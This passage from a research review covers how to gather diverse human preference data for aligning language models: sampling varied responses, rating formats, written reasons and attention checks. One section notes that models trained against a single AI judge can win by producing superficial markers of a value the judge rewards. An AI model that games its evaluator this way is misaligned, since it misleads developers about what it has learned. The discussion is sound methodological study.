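On the survey's prompts, writing four responses together raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%. The instruction didn't name either value. Both shares may be lower in Community Alignment's opening turns, since only three of the four responses were written together.

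Negative correlation alone can't explain these gains. If 4% of responses are traditional, at most 16% of sets of four could contain one, even if no set contained two. Allowing for differences between prompts and models raises this limit only to about 22%, and the limit for survival values is about 44%. So the instruction must also have made these values more common overall. A team could get a similar effect by asking for a traditional response in a separate request. Zhang and colleagues did something close to this for their survey by telling the model which value dimension to vary.

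In one example, a user writes "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four responses that GPT-4o generated independently all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it generated four together, one treated the wish to chat as a sign that the user needed a break, one offered to talk through the task, one suggested working on it for five minutes, and one praised slowing down for its own sake. These differences concern work and leisure, and don't correspond closely to either Inglehart-Welzel dimension. Generating responses together had a smaller effect on Qwen2.5-72B, which happily agreed to chat in all four.

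### The training experiment

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn preferences. They took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM, kept 608 for testing, and compared three sources of candidate responses:

- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sampled independently
- PRISM's original responses, sampled independently from 21 models
- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with the responses written together

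A GPT-4o judge, rather than people, supplied the preferences. For each of the four values, it compared the candidates in pairs and chose the one that expressed that value most. This simulated four participants who each cared about a single value.

The researchers then tried to steer two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using four methods. The simplest was to put ten prompts and their chosen responses in the model's instructions. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the chosen responses. The third added DPO to supervised fine-tuning, and the fourth added group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the judge compares each with a candidate from the dataset, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

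The table gives some of the win rates, which show how often the judge found more of the target value in the steered model's response than in the original model's. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Target value | Method | Llama model | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | DPO | 8B | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | DPO | 70B | 58% | 60% | 85% |
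| Self-expression | DPO | 8B | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Secular-rational | DPO | 70B | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Secular-rational | GRPO | 70B | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| Survival | Ten examples | 70B | 43% | 52% | 53% |
| Survival | Ten examples | 8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |

Writing the responses together gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was giving the smaller model ten examples of survival values, which made its responses less survival-oriented than before. With the larger model, the same method had no clear advantage over PRISM's original responses.

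The overall pattern probably arose because the judge often had to choose among responses that did not differ in the value being judged. If four condolences are equally secular, they tie for most traditional and the software picks one arbitrarily, so training on that pick teaches the model nothing about tradition.

Fine-tuning on PRISM's original responses produced win rates of 60–65% for survival values, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they describe all the methods as failing with independently sampled responses. The gains from writing responses together were large for traditional and survival values but modest for secular-rational values, probably because the original models already leaned toward them.

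The two Llama sources give the clearest comparison of sampling methods, because the same model wrote both sets of candidates. PRISM's responses came from 2023 models and were much shorter, so they differ in more than the sampling method.

The GRPO results also need some caution. Models trained on independently sampled responses tended to break down, in some cases answering "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers often used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which also limits how far the trained model's values can shift. But training on responses written together worked better even where the penalties were equal. For example, when the researchers steered the 8B model towards traditional values, these responses gave a win rate of 83%, compared with 51% for independent samples from Llama.

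### A judge in place of people

The same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and scored the results. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, it was 86% accurate for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. These figures give half credit when only one of the two labels, the judge's or the human's, was a tie.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors don't undermine their main point because, whatever the judge was measuring, models could learn its preferences from one kind of candidate set and mostly couldn't from the others. This is a good defence of the negative result, since models that can't learn one consistent preference from thousands of examples are unlikely to do better with the noisier choices of real people.

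It helps less with the positive result, which Zhang and colleagues call "comparatively weaker". Using one judge throughout also means a model could win by learning superficial signs of a value that the judge rewards.

A judge looking for reason and evidence may reward a response for announcing that point of view even when the advice has hardly changed. This may have happened to some extent in the training experiment, where the instruction was simpler than the one used later for Community Alignment and didn't tell the model to avoid such announcements. One Llama response written under it begins "As someone who values productivity, I have to ask". After seeing ten secular-rational examples, the 8B model opened its answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and later called itself a critical thinker.

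Real participants also choose responses for many reasons besides values, and these can outweigh differences in values. Movva and colleagues found that direct, relevant responses in Community Alignment had a win rate 36 percentage points higher, while responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Community Alignment's human choices to steer it towards national value profiles. The model moved moderately closer to India's profile but no closer to Brazil's. This is a poor test of the sampling method because Community Alignment was designed to capture disagreement within countries, while the test measured how closely the model matched a national average.

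A direct test would randomly assign participants to see either independently sampled responses or responses written together. Researchers could then train a model on each group's choices and compare how well the two models predict new choices by people in both groups. These new choices would be among a separate set of varied responses, preferably written by humans. Community Alignment can't support this comparison because the responses in every candidate set were written together.

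### Irrelevant values, caricatures and style

A model told to be diverse can bring up values that are irrelevant to the request. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues concluded from examples that people mostly rejected these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on this data could wrongly learn that people dislike environmental advice, and apply this to questions where the environment matters.

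The same could happen with religion. If Llama's "traditional" response to a question about productivity quotes scripture, a devout participant may reject it as out of place. From the data, it would then seem that this person doesn't want religious responses at all, even after a death in the family.

Having one model write all the candidates increases the risk of caricature, because Llama's responses may reflect stereotypes of the people who hold each set of values. Some views may also be missing because safety training makes the model less likely to express them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason that training on their own dataset barely changed models' scores on gender equality. Participants in Community Alignment could choose only among the versions of traditional values that Llama produced.

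Another way to get varied responses is to use several models, as PRISM did with 21. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's candidates differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's had a fairly consistent style and differed more in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations or optimism versus criticism. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the two teams generated responses. But some of the contrast could arise because PRISM's models were older and its participants asked about abortion and other subjects that models often refuse to discuss, while Community Alignment's prepared prompts avoided politics.

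Even in Community Alignment, the responses still varied somewhat in style. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each preference differed from person to person, and people differed by far the most over paragraphs versus lists. Most people preferred lists, but about 18% preferred paragraphs. The ordinary response in each opening turn may contribute to the variation in style, because it had its own instruction about length.

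If traditional responses tend to be longer or have fewer bullet points, researchers can't tell whether someone chose a response for its values or its format. A team can reduce this problem by asking the model for the same length and layout in every response, then checking that it complied. The team should also have people who hold those values read a sample of the responses and mark any they find insulting, implausible or irrelevant.

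### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how similar models' responses are without focusing on values. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times. They then scored how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

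In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a social media page about success. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the responses appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

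*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the time example with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The responses had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than two groups. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than the sculptor or the pickpocket. Of the 12 topics tested, time also produced some of the least varied responses.

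Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious criticism concerns the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with scores for responses to unrelated prompts, which are close to 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated prompts only as a reference for the scale.

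Nobody in this dispute has a good human baseline. People might choose the river just as often, since it is a very old metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

The dispute doesn't directly affect the case for varying candidates by value. Two condolences can share most of their words even if only one mentions God, so textual similarity is a poor measure of what a preference dataset needs. Zhang and colleagues measured values, but they compared the models with people's choices, not with responses people had written. A dataset also needs candidates that differ in values, whether or not people would write more varied ones than models do. If people asked to comfort a stranger also wrote secular condolences 96% of the time, we would learn just as little from their responses about preferences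 on faith.

The amount of work on the problem in 2026 suggests that newer models still have it. *PRISM* (2026), a training-method paper unrelated to the PRISM dataset, still describes models as concentrating on a small set of familiar answers. But the 21-model evaluation is from early 2025, and its result for values may not hold for models from late 2026, so a team should measure this in the model it plans to use.

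### Other ways to get varied responses

Researchers have tried to increase variety by changing how a model samples words, what its instructions say, and how it is trained.

Changing the sampling rule is the easiest method, but it has a poor record. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the range of permitted words to the model's confidence, and 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p had never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why existing sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful diversity, and cautions against judging diversity separately from quality, since four responses may differ only because three of them are bad.

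Instructions can do more, but a team should check what has changed. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the responses varied much more by a standard measure. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several responses and the probability of each. Like negatively correlated sampling, it has the model write the responses together, but it doesn't ask for different values. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did no better overall than asking for all the answers at once. In a test on simple questions, where models could give up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when the request for all the answers was in the user's message and 76% when it was in the system prompt, the standing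 instructions a model receives before the conversation. Meta put its request for diverse values in the system prompt, so a team copying the method should try both positions.

Other methods change the model or filter its output. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on varied but valid responses, and DivPO, which keeps rare, high-quality responses when selecting training data. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give a different kind of answer for each special marker. These methods could produce variety by default, but a team would have to train its own model before collecting any preferences. Most also aim for variety in general, so they may produce different plots for a story but nothing that divides people by values.

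Another possible way to vary the responses is to generate them in one language and translate them into another. Zhang and colleagues suggest this because some models expressed different values in Hindi, but they didn't test it.

People can also supply responses that the models leave out. In the small study that preceded their survey, Zhang and colleagues invited participants to describe a better response when none of those shown met their expectations. A team could do the same in a pilot, add the missing kinds of response to its candidate sets, and have people from the relevant communities edit them. This is slower than using a model alone, but of these methods, only this one can reveal options the model would never have written.

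Before the main collection, the team can generate candidates for a few hundred prompts by two or three methods and compare the results. A judge model can estimate how many sets include a response expressing each value the team cares about, and human readers can check a sample of its judgments. Movva and colleagues' method can find differences nobody thought to look for. It trains a small neural network on the differences between paired responses, then has a language model describe each pattern the network finds, such as "uses emojis" or "recommends off-the-beaten-path options". If the responses differ mainly in length and formatting, the team can change its instructions before it pays participants to choose.

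## Recording preferences: sliders, choices and written reasons

A participant who reads four condolence messages may love one, find two acceptable and feel insulted by the last. If the participant can only choose the best response, the dataset will record the favourite but not that another message was insulting. The question format therefore limits what a model can learn about a person's preferences, however well the team chose the people and the responses.

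### What each format records

Four responses form six pairs, and the formats differ in how many of these pairs they put in order.

| Format | Pairs in order, out of six | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 1 | Any view of the other two responses |
| Best of four | 3 | The order of the three losing responses |
| Full ranking | 6 | How far apart the responses are |
| Rating of each response | Up to 6 | The order of any responses with equal ratings |

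Community Alignment has annotators choose the best of four responses, so the data doesn't distinguish an insulting condolence from an acceptable one that was the annotator's second choice. Asking for the worst response too would take one more click and would put five of the six pairs in order, all except the middle two.

Instead of splitting a choice among four into three pairs, a developer can train on it as a single event. If r is a response's score, the probability of choosing A is

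e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))

With only two responses, this is the usual σ(r_A − r_B). A full ranking of four responses counts as three choices in a row: the best of the four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two. This assumes that people choose third place as carefully as first, which may not hold when they get tired.

Ratings also record how strongly someone prefers one response to another, and of these formats only a rating can show that someone disliked all four responses. But the standard formulas for reward models and DPO use only the order, so they treat ratings of 90 and 10 the same as ratings of 52 and 50. To use this information, developers have to change the training, for example by dropping near-ties or requiring a larger difference in score when two ratings are further apart.

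Near-ties are common. When Kirk and colleagues counted ratings within five points of each other as a tie, 20% of PRISM's contests between models were ties. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors can declare a tie themselves, the figure was 31%. A format that forces people to choose would record a preference in each of these cases.

### PRISM's slider

Kirk and colleagues chose a slider, or visual analogue scale, partly because it encourages people to answer subjectively and shows how strongly they feel. They also note that researchers can turn ratings into rankings, but not the reverse. The software hid the numerical score so that participants wouldn't fix on particular values or base one conversation's ratings on another's.

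PRISM's ratings have spikes at 1, 50 and 100. The spikes at 1 and 100 come from people dragging the slider all the way to "Terrible" or "Perfect". The spike at 50 comes from people leaving the slider where it started, so a rating of 50 might mean that the response was average or that the participant didn't judge it. A team can avoid this ambiguity by showing no marker until the participant clicks on the line.

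Ratings also changed during a conversation. In opening turns, most people used more than half of the scale, and their ratings centred at or slightly above the middle. In later turns, both responses came from the model the participant already liked, and the ratings were higher and closer together. Averaging all of a model's ratings would therefore overrate models that often won the opening turn.

A single rating can't show which qualities a person liked, so PRISM also asked participants how well their favourite model had done on separate attributes, such as factual accuracy and creativity, and how much each had mattered in choosing it over the others. Participants didn't rate the other models this way, so the data don't show how accurate or creative they found them. Kirk and colleagues also caution that participants may judge accuracy poorly and be swayed by formatting and first impressions.

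Separate ratings can reveal mixed feelings about a response that one overall score would merge. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses on five attributes. When people rated a response as emotionally aware, they also rated it as toxic 20.8% of the time and as stereotypically biased 33.5% of the time.

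The slider has two main drawbacks. Placing a marker on a line takes more thought than picking a favourite, which makes each person's answers noisier, and one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's. Kirk and colleagues say that, in hindsight, it might have been wiser to make participants rank the responses, or to collect both rankings and ratings, although doing both would be more tiring.

Another suggestion is to ask participants how much they would pay for a response, which would put everyone's answers in the same unit. But £5 means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the answers would partly measure income.

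### Whether a wide gap means a strong preference

Suppose three people use a slider to rate responses X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55 | 50 |
| Ben | 52 | 50 |
| Chloe | 10 | 90 |
| Average | 39 | 63 |

Two of the three prefer X, but Y has a much higher average. Chloe may care far more than the others because X mocks her religion, in which case the average better reflects what is at stake. Or she may drag the slider to the ends for everything while Ana and Ben barely move it. If so, Chloe would outvote two people because of how she uses a slider.

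These six numbers can't show which explanation is right, but each person's other ratings may help. The usual method is to standardise within each person:

standardised rating = (rating − the person's average rating) / the person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the person's ratings spread. The next table shows the gap between X and Y for each person. A positive number means the person prefers X.

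| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | +5 | +2 | −80 | −24.3 |
| Standardised, if everyone's standard deviation is 25 | +0.2 | +0.08 | −3.2 | −0.97 |
| Standardised, if the standard deviations are 4, 1 and 40 | +1.25 | +2 | −2 | +0.42 |

If all three normally use the slider the same way, Chloe's gap is unusually large and Y still wins. But if Chloe's ratings are always far apart and the others' are always close together, X wins.

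Standardising a person's ratings requires plenty of them. With only two ratings, the preferred response would always be one standard deviation above the person's average and the other response one below, so the result would be the same as a simple vote. PRISM's participants rated about 49 responses each, which is enough to estimate roughly how much a person's ratings vary.

Standardising can also remove real differences. Kirk and colleagues imagine an optimist who rates everything highly and a pessimist who rates everything low. The pessimist may be a harsh judge, or may come from a community that all the models serve badly. Subtracting each person's average makes them look equally satisfied, which in the second case would hide unfairness that a diverse dataset should reveal. Kirk and colleagues say PRISM can't separate these explanations.

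The original and standardised ratings put PRISM's models in the same order. But this doesn't show that standardising is harmless when researchers ask how well the models serve a particular group.

A team could get better evidence by having everyone rate the same few responses, including some that almost nobody could like, such as a garbled answer or one about the wrong subject. If Ana gives a garbled answer 45, her five-point preference for X may be fairly strong. If she gives it 2, she can use the whole slider and probably doesn't care much about the difference between X and Y. These responses should avoid religion, politics and other subjects people disagree about, because they are meant to measure how people use the slider.

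Choices and rankings avoid the problem by giving each person the same weight, but this is also a judgement about fairness, because it treats Ben's slight preference and Chloe's distress as equal. For a developer who wants to avoid seriously offending a minority, discarding strength of preference could be worse than measuring it badly.

### Habits that differ between groups

People have response styles, habits of using a scale that have little to do with what they are rating. Some favour the ends and others stay near the middle. Ali and colleagues cite Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010), who found that a scale's format affects how often people give extreme answers, and Douven and Schupbach (2018) on the tendency to avoid the ends of agree-disagree scales.

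If response styles differ between countries, averaging slider ratings can give more weight to the country whose people use more of the slider. Suppose two countries supply equal numbers of participants. In the first, 60% prefer X and 40% prefer Y, always by 30 points. In the second, 30% prefer X and 70% prefer Y, always by 10 points. Y is preferred by 55% of all participants, but X has the higher average rating by one point. If the 30-point gaps reflect a habit of moving the slider further, choosing by average rating gives the wrong response.

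Standardising would fix this example, but would be a mistake if people in the first country really cared three times as much. The problem resembles failures of measurement invariance in surveys, where equal answers can reflect different opinions. Before deciding whether to adjust, a team could compare how people in each country rate the same obviously bad responses.

Kirk and colleagues found only very minor differences in ratings between PRISM's demographic groups. This is weak evidence about differences between countries in general, because PRISM recruited fluent English speakers from one online panel.

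### Varying the scale

Ali and colleagues tested whether finer ratings are more useful for training. They used a small model with no safety filtering to generate responses to prompts related to gender. Each participant rated five responses on five attributes, using a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs.

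The researchers then made three versions of the toxicity ratings. One kept all five points, another merged them into disagree, neutral and agree, and the last kept only disagree and agree. They used DPO to train seven models on each version and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' responses. Its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

| Version of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
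|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 |
| Three points | −0.225 |
| Two points | −0.198 |

The five-point version reduced toxicity by 22% more than the two-point version. However, everyone had used the same five-point scale, and the researchers simplified the ratings afterwards. The experiment therefore measures how discarding detail from the ratings affects training. It doesn't test whether people given only two options would have answered differently, more quickly or more consistently. The two-point version also left out neutral ratings, so some of its disadvantage may come from having fewer examples.

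A second comparison kept the five-point scale but varied how the researchers handled disagreement between participants.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating did best, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. But the versions of the dataset also differed in size. People disagreed about roughly 85% of responses, so the unanimous version would have contained only about 260 responses, which likely explains why models learned little from it. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because each gives at most one label per response. Averaging did much better, probably because it kept some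 information about how strongly people agreed.

The outcome in both comparisons was lower toxicity, a single goal for everyone, so neither shows which scale would best help a model learn that people want different things.

Ratings and choices can also differ in how easy they are to learn from. Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, which found that five-point ratings were easier for reward models to learn from than choices between two options, with similar agreement between participants. A better test for a diverse preference dataset would randomly assign people to choose between, rank or rate the same responses, then compare how well each format predicts their later choices. Each format should get the same amount of paid time, because ranking or rating several responses takes longer than making a single choice.

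Without such a test, a sensible compromise is to ask participants to pick the best and worst of four responses and then rate only those two. The choices put five of the six pairs in order, and the ratings show whether even the best response was any good. The software should also let people say that two responses are equally good.

### Reasons in participants' own words

Two people may choose the same religious condolence for different reasons, one because it mentions God and the other because it is the shortest. Their choices look identical, but they will probably disagree when the religious response is the longest. A written reason can reveal this difference after a single choice.

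PRISM asked participants for one comment at the end of each conversation, and these averaged 29 words. Community Alignment includes written reasons for 44% of its comparisons, about 103,000 in total. Zhang and colleagues argue that reasons for individual comparisons may be easier to use in training. In one of their examples, a participant prefers a response because it recognises that children develop at their own pace. If each reason took 30 seconds to write, all 103,000 would have cost Meta about $24,000 to $77,000 at the rates it paid.

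As an example of how to train on such reasons, Zhang and colleagues cite Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. That method adds a second task to DPO. As well as learning which response won, the model learns to write an explanation of why it won:

total loss = DPO loss − γ × log P(reason | prompt, winning response, losing response)

Training lowers the total loss, so it makes the recorded reason more probable. The number γ sets the weight of the reasons relative to the choices. Just and colleagues report that models trained this way needed as little as a third of the data that ordinary DPO did. With equal data, the method improved the win rate against a model without preference training by 8–9%. It also reduced the tendency to write overlong answers.

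However, a language model wrote all the reasons in those experiments. It was given the response the participant had chosen and generated a plausible explanation, which could describe how the responses differed but had no information about the participant's thinking behind it. If someone chose a religious condolence because it was short, the model would probably still mention faith. The experiments show that explanations can make training more efficient, but they aren't evidence that collecting people's own reasons is worth the cost.

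In later work, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used people's written reasons to train judge models, which critique two responses before naming the better one. A judge can name the right response half the time by guessing, so training that rewards only correct verdicts also rewards some bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues instead rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. Because human critiques are expensive, they also trained a second model to predict this reward for examples without one. On several benchmarks, their judges consistently outperformed those trained on verdicts alone.

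Human critiques are still scarce in this research. *EnGRICH* (2026) includes 60,000 pairs of responses, 12,000 of which have guidance based on human critiques. Community Alignment has more than eight times as many written reasons, although most are only a sentence or two.

The training data for *EnGRICH* covers mathematics, code, safety and writing as well as general requests. In mathematics and code, a good critique usually identifies an error that anyone would want to avoid. But on religion or family, two opposite critiques may both be sincere, and rewarding a judge for matching the one in the data would teach it an arbitrary view unless it was also told who wrote it. Researchers could use Community Alignment to test directly whether written reasons help predict a person's choices. They could train one model on some of each person's choices and another on the same choices with reasons,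 then compare how well the two predict that person's remaining choices.

If a team can't collect a written reason for every comparison, it should randomly select which comparisons to ask about, because participants who choose for themselves may mostly explain preferences that are easy to put into words. The team should also let people write in their own language, and it will need to check that the reasons are genuine.

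### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

Written reasons can also help a company revise the rules it sets for its models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged responses to prompts where the best behaviour was a matter of opinion. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their reasons in their native language.

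Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, with four responses to each. A model wrote three of the responses to reflect different opinions about the ideal answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked all four and explained their ranking. They then rated a list of possible criteria for a good response and could add their own.

OpenAI compared these preferences with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the document. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted some vague rules, and OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings.

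The team used the reasons to propose changes in two ways. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and checked whether rankings based on that wording matched the participants' rankings more closely. In the second method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, then had a model judge whether people's written reasons supported each one. The automated method missed that people wanted the AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it. The second method wouldn't work with a million participants, though, because one researcher couldn't read all their reasons.

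After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes and rejected or postponed others. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Asking them would have been a useful check, because a reason for preferring one response about one election doesn't necessarily support a general rule about politics.

### How CoVal turns opinions into scores

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria from this study as a dataset. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (the response should do this). They could also write and rate their own. After removing unclear or irrelevant entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

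For one prompt, about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted the response to cite real trials, present both sides and avoid implying that poor people are lazy. On average, they opposed taking a clear side. A ranking of four responses could show that people liked the most balanced one, but not whether they liked it for its balance, its evidence or its tone.

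The full version of CoVal keeps criteria that contradict each other. A response's score depends on which criteria it meets, and each one contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The researchers add these contributions and divide by the highest total a response could get. The fourth root of the number of raters gives slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. Participants never saw or rated each other's additions, so a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 has only one rater and also contributes 10. This weighting protects unusual views, but it lets one person's strong opinion count as much as the moderate support of 16 people. The average rating also has the same problem as PRISM's slider, since one person's 10 may be another's 6.

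A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt and weights them equally. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. It is therefore a poor choice for a developer trying to learn what minorities want.

To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. For 140 of the prompts, they ranked three responses: the earlier favourite and two rewrites of it, one based on the criteria and one aimed at general helpfulness. In both versions of CoVal, the higher-scoring response won slightly over 60% of individual judgements, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the group did.

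The lower figure for individuals is partly unavoidable. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, no single score can predict more than 60% of their choices. A developer could predict more of them by calculating separate scores for people who rated the criteria differently.

The criteria also let readers check why a model scored well. One prompt comes from a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5-Thinking scored higher than GPT-5-Chat partly because it encouraged the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks an AI shouldn't give this advice can remove that criterion and compare the scores again. GPT-5-Thinking would still score higher, because it also provided conversation starters and a short script, another criterion that GPT-5-Chat did not meet.

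## Checking that answers are attentive, honest and written by people

Someone paid to compare condolence messages can click without reading them, or paste them into a chatbot and ask which is best. If the task had correct answers, a team could spot this by comparing each participant's choices with those answers or with what most people chose. But preferences have no correct answers, and a team trying to capture disagreement can't treat a minority choice as a mistake.

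*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) describes three kinds of participant whose labels differ from the majority's on subjective tasks: spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who interpret the material differently. A filter based on agreement with the majority may remove people of the third kind before it removes spammers. Suppose participants choose among four responses in a shuffled order. Someone who clicks at random will pick the majority's favourite 25% of the time. A devout participant who nearly always picks a religious response that few others like might pick the majority's favourite only 10% of the time, so the filter would remove the devout participant first.

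A safer method is to compare each participant's answers with one another, or to ask a few questions that people of any values should answer alike. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how people labelled a dataset, gives an example involving offensive tweets. Each batch of 40 questions included one that told participants which answer to give, two repeated questions, and two tweets on which the researchers expected everyone to agree. The researchers removed any batch with at least two wrong answers to these five questions, which was 12% of the data.

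### Meta's attention tests and audits

Meta put a similar test into Community Alignment's ten practice tasks. In 9.4% of them, only one of the four responses was relevant. For example, when the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, one response was an essay, and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The right choice doesn't depend on anyone's values, so devout and secular participants should be equally able to pass.

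The test was quite lenient, however. With 9.4% of tasks being tests, a person doing ten tasks would see about one, but Meta removed people only after two failures. If the tests fell randomly among exactly ten tasks per person, someone clicking at random would have failed twice only about 15% of the time. Meta also kept each group of 500 participants in training until the group had passed at least 85% of its tests. But someone clicking at random passes a quarter of the time, so a group could reach 85% with 100 such people in it if everyone else passed every test.

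Attention tests can also be too easy to recognise. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) notes that people can pass an obvious check and still do the real task badly. Meta's test looked like an ordinary task, but it only required telling a joke from an essay, which takes a glance. It could catch someone who read nothing, but probably not someone who read only the first line of each response.

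The audits of written reasons were more demanding. During training, participants had to justify every choice. Staff at Meta and the labelling company rated the reasons in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality, and a group could move on only if at least 85% were medium or high. In the main phase, Meta asked for reasons on 28% of choices and audited them similarly. It removed people who wrote two or more poor reasons, pasted the same text repeatedly, or seemed to be using AI. Zhang and colleagues say they mainly tried to help people improve, but they removed at least 350 people, equivalent to about a tenth of the number of participants in the final dataset.

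### PRISM's request not to use AI

PRISM relied more on trust. Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to use AI to write their texts, appealed to their integrity and their importance to the research, and warned that anyone who used AI wouldn't be paid. The researchers did not use software to prevent it.

Afterwards, the researchers took 25 texts at random from each of four types: instructions for an ideal AI, self-descriptions, opening prompts and final comments. One of the paper's authors read all 100 and judged that people had written every one. The researchers also ran an AI-text detector on the 46 texts longer than 50 words. For 35 of them, it put the probability of AI writing at 1% or less. A second author read the other 11 and also found no AI writing.

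The detector was unreliable. It gave an 88.1% probability of AI authorship to a comment about cooking advice that ended "Not everything is US based", though both readers thought a person had very likely written it.

Finding no AI writing in 100 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For any one type of text, with only 25 checked, the limit is about 11%. Both figures assume that a reader can recognise AI writing, which is doubtful for a 13-word prompt. The check also wouldn't detect people who wrote their own texts but moved the sliders carelessly.

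### Whom the checks remove

Attention varies between groups, so removing inattentive people can partly undo the balance that quotas create. Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, tested attention in a randomly recruited online panel in Germany. The introduction to a question about leaving the European Union told people to click on the survey's logo instead of answering. Whether people followed the instruction was related to their age, gender, education, survey experience and device, and depended heavily on the length of the text. Rettig and Blom conclude that removing those who fail is likely to bias the sample, and recommend shortening the questions instead.

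In a review of earlier studies, several reported lower attention among younger or less educated people, but others found no difference. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* found that only age and race consistently correlated with passing its checks, both modestly. The size of the problem therefore depends on the check and the sample, so a team has to measure it in its own data.

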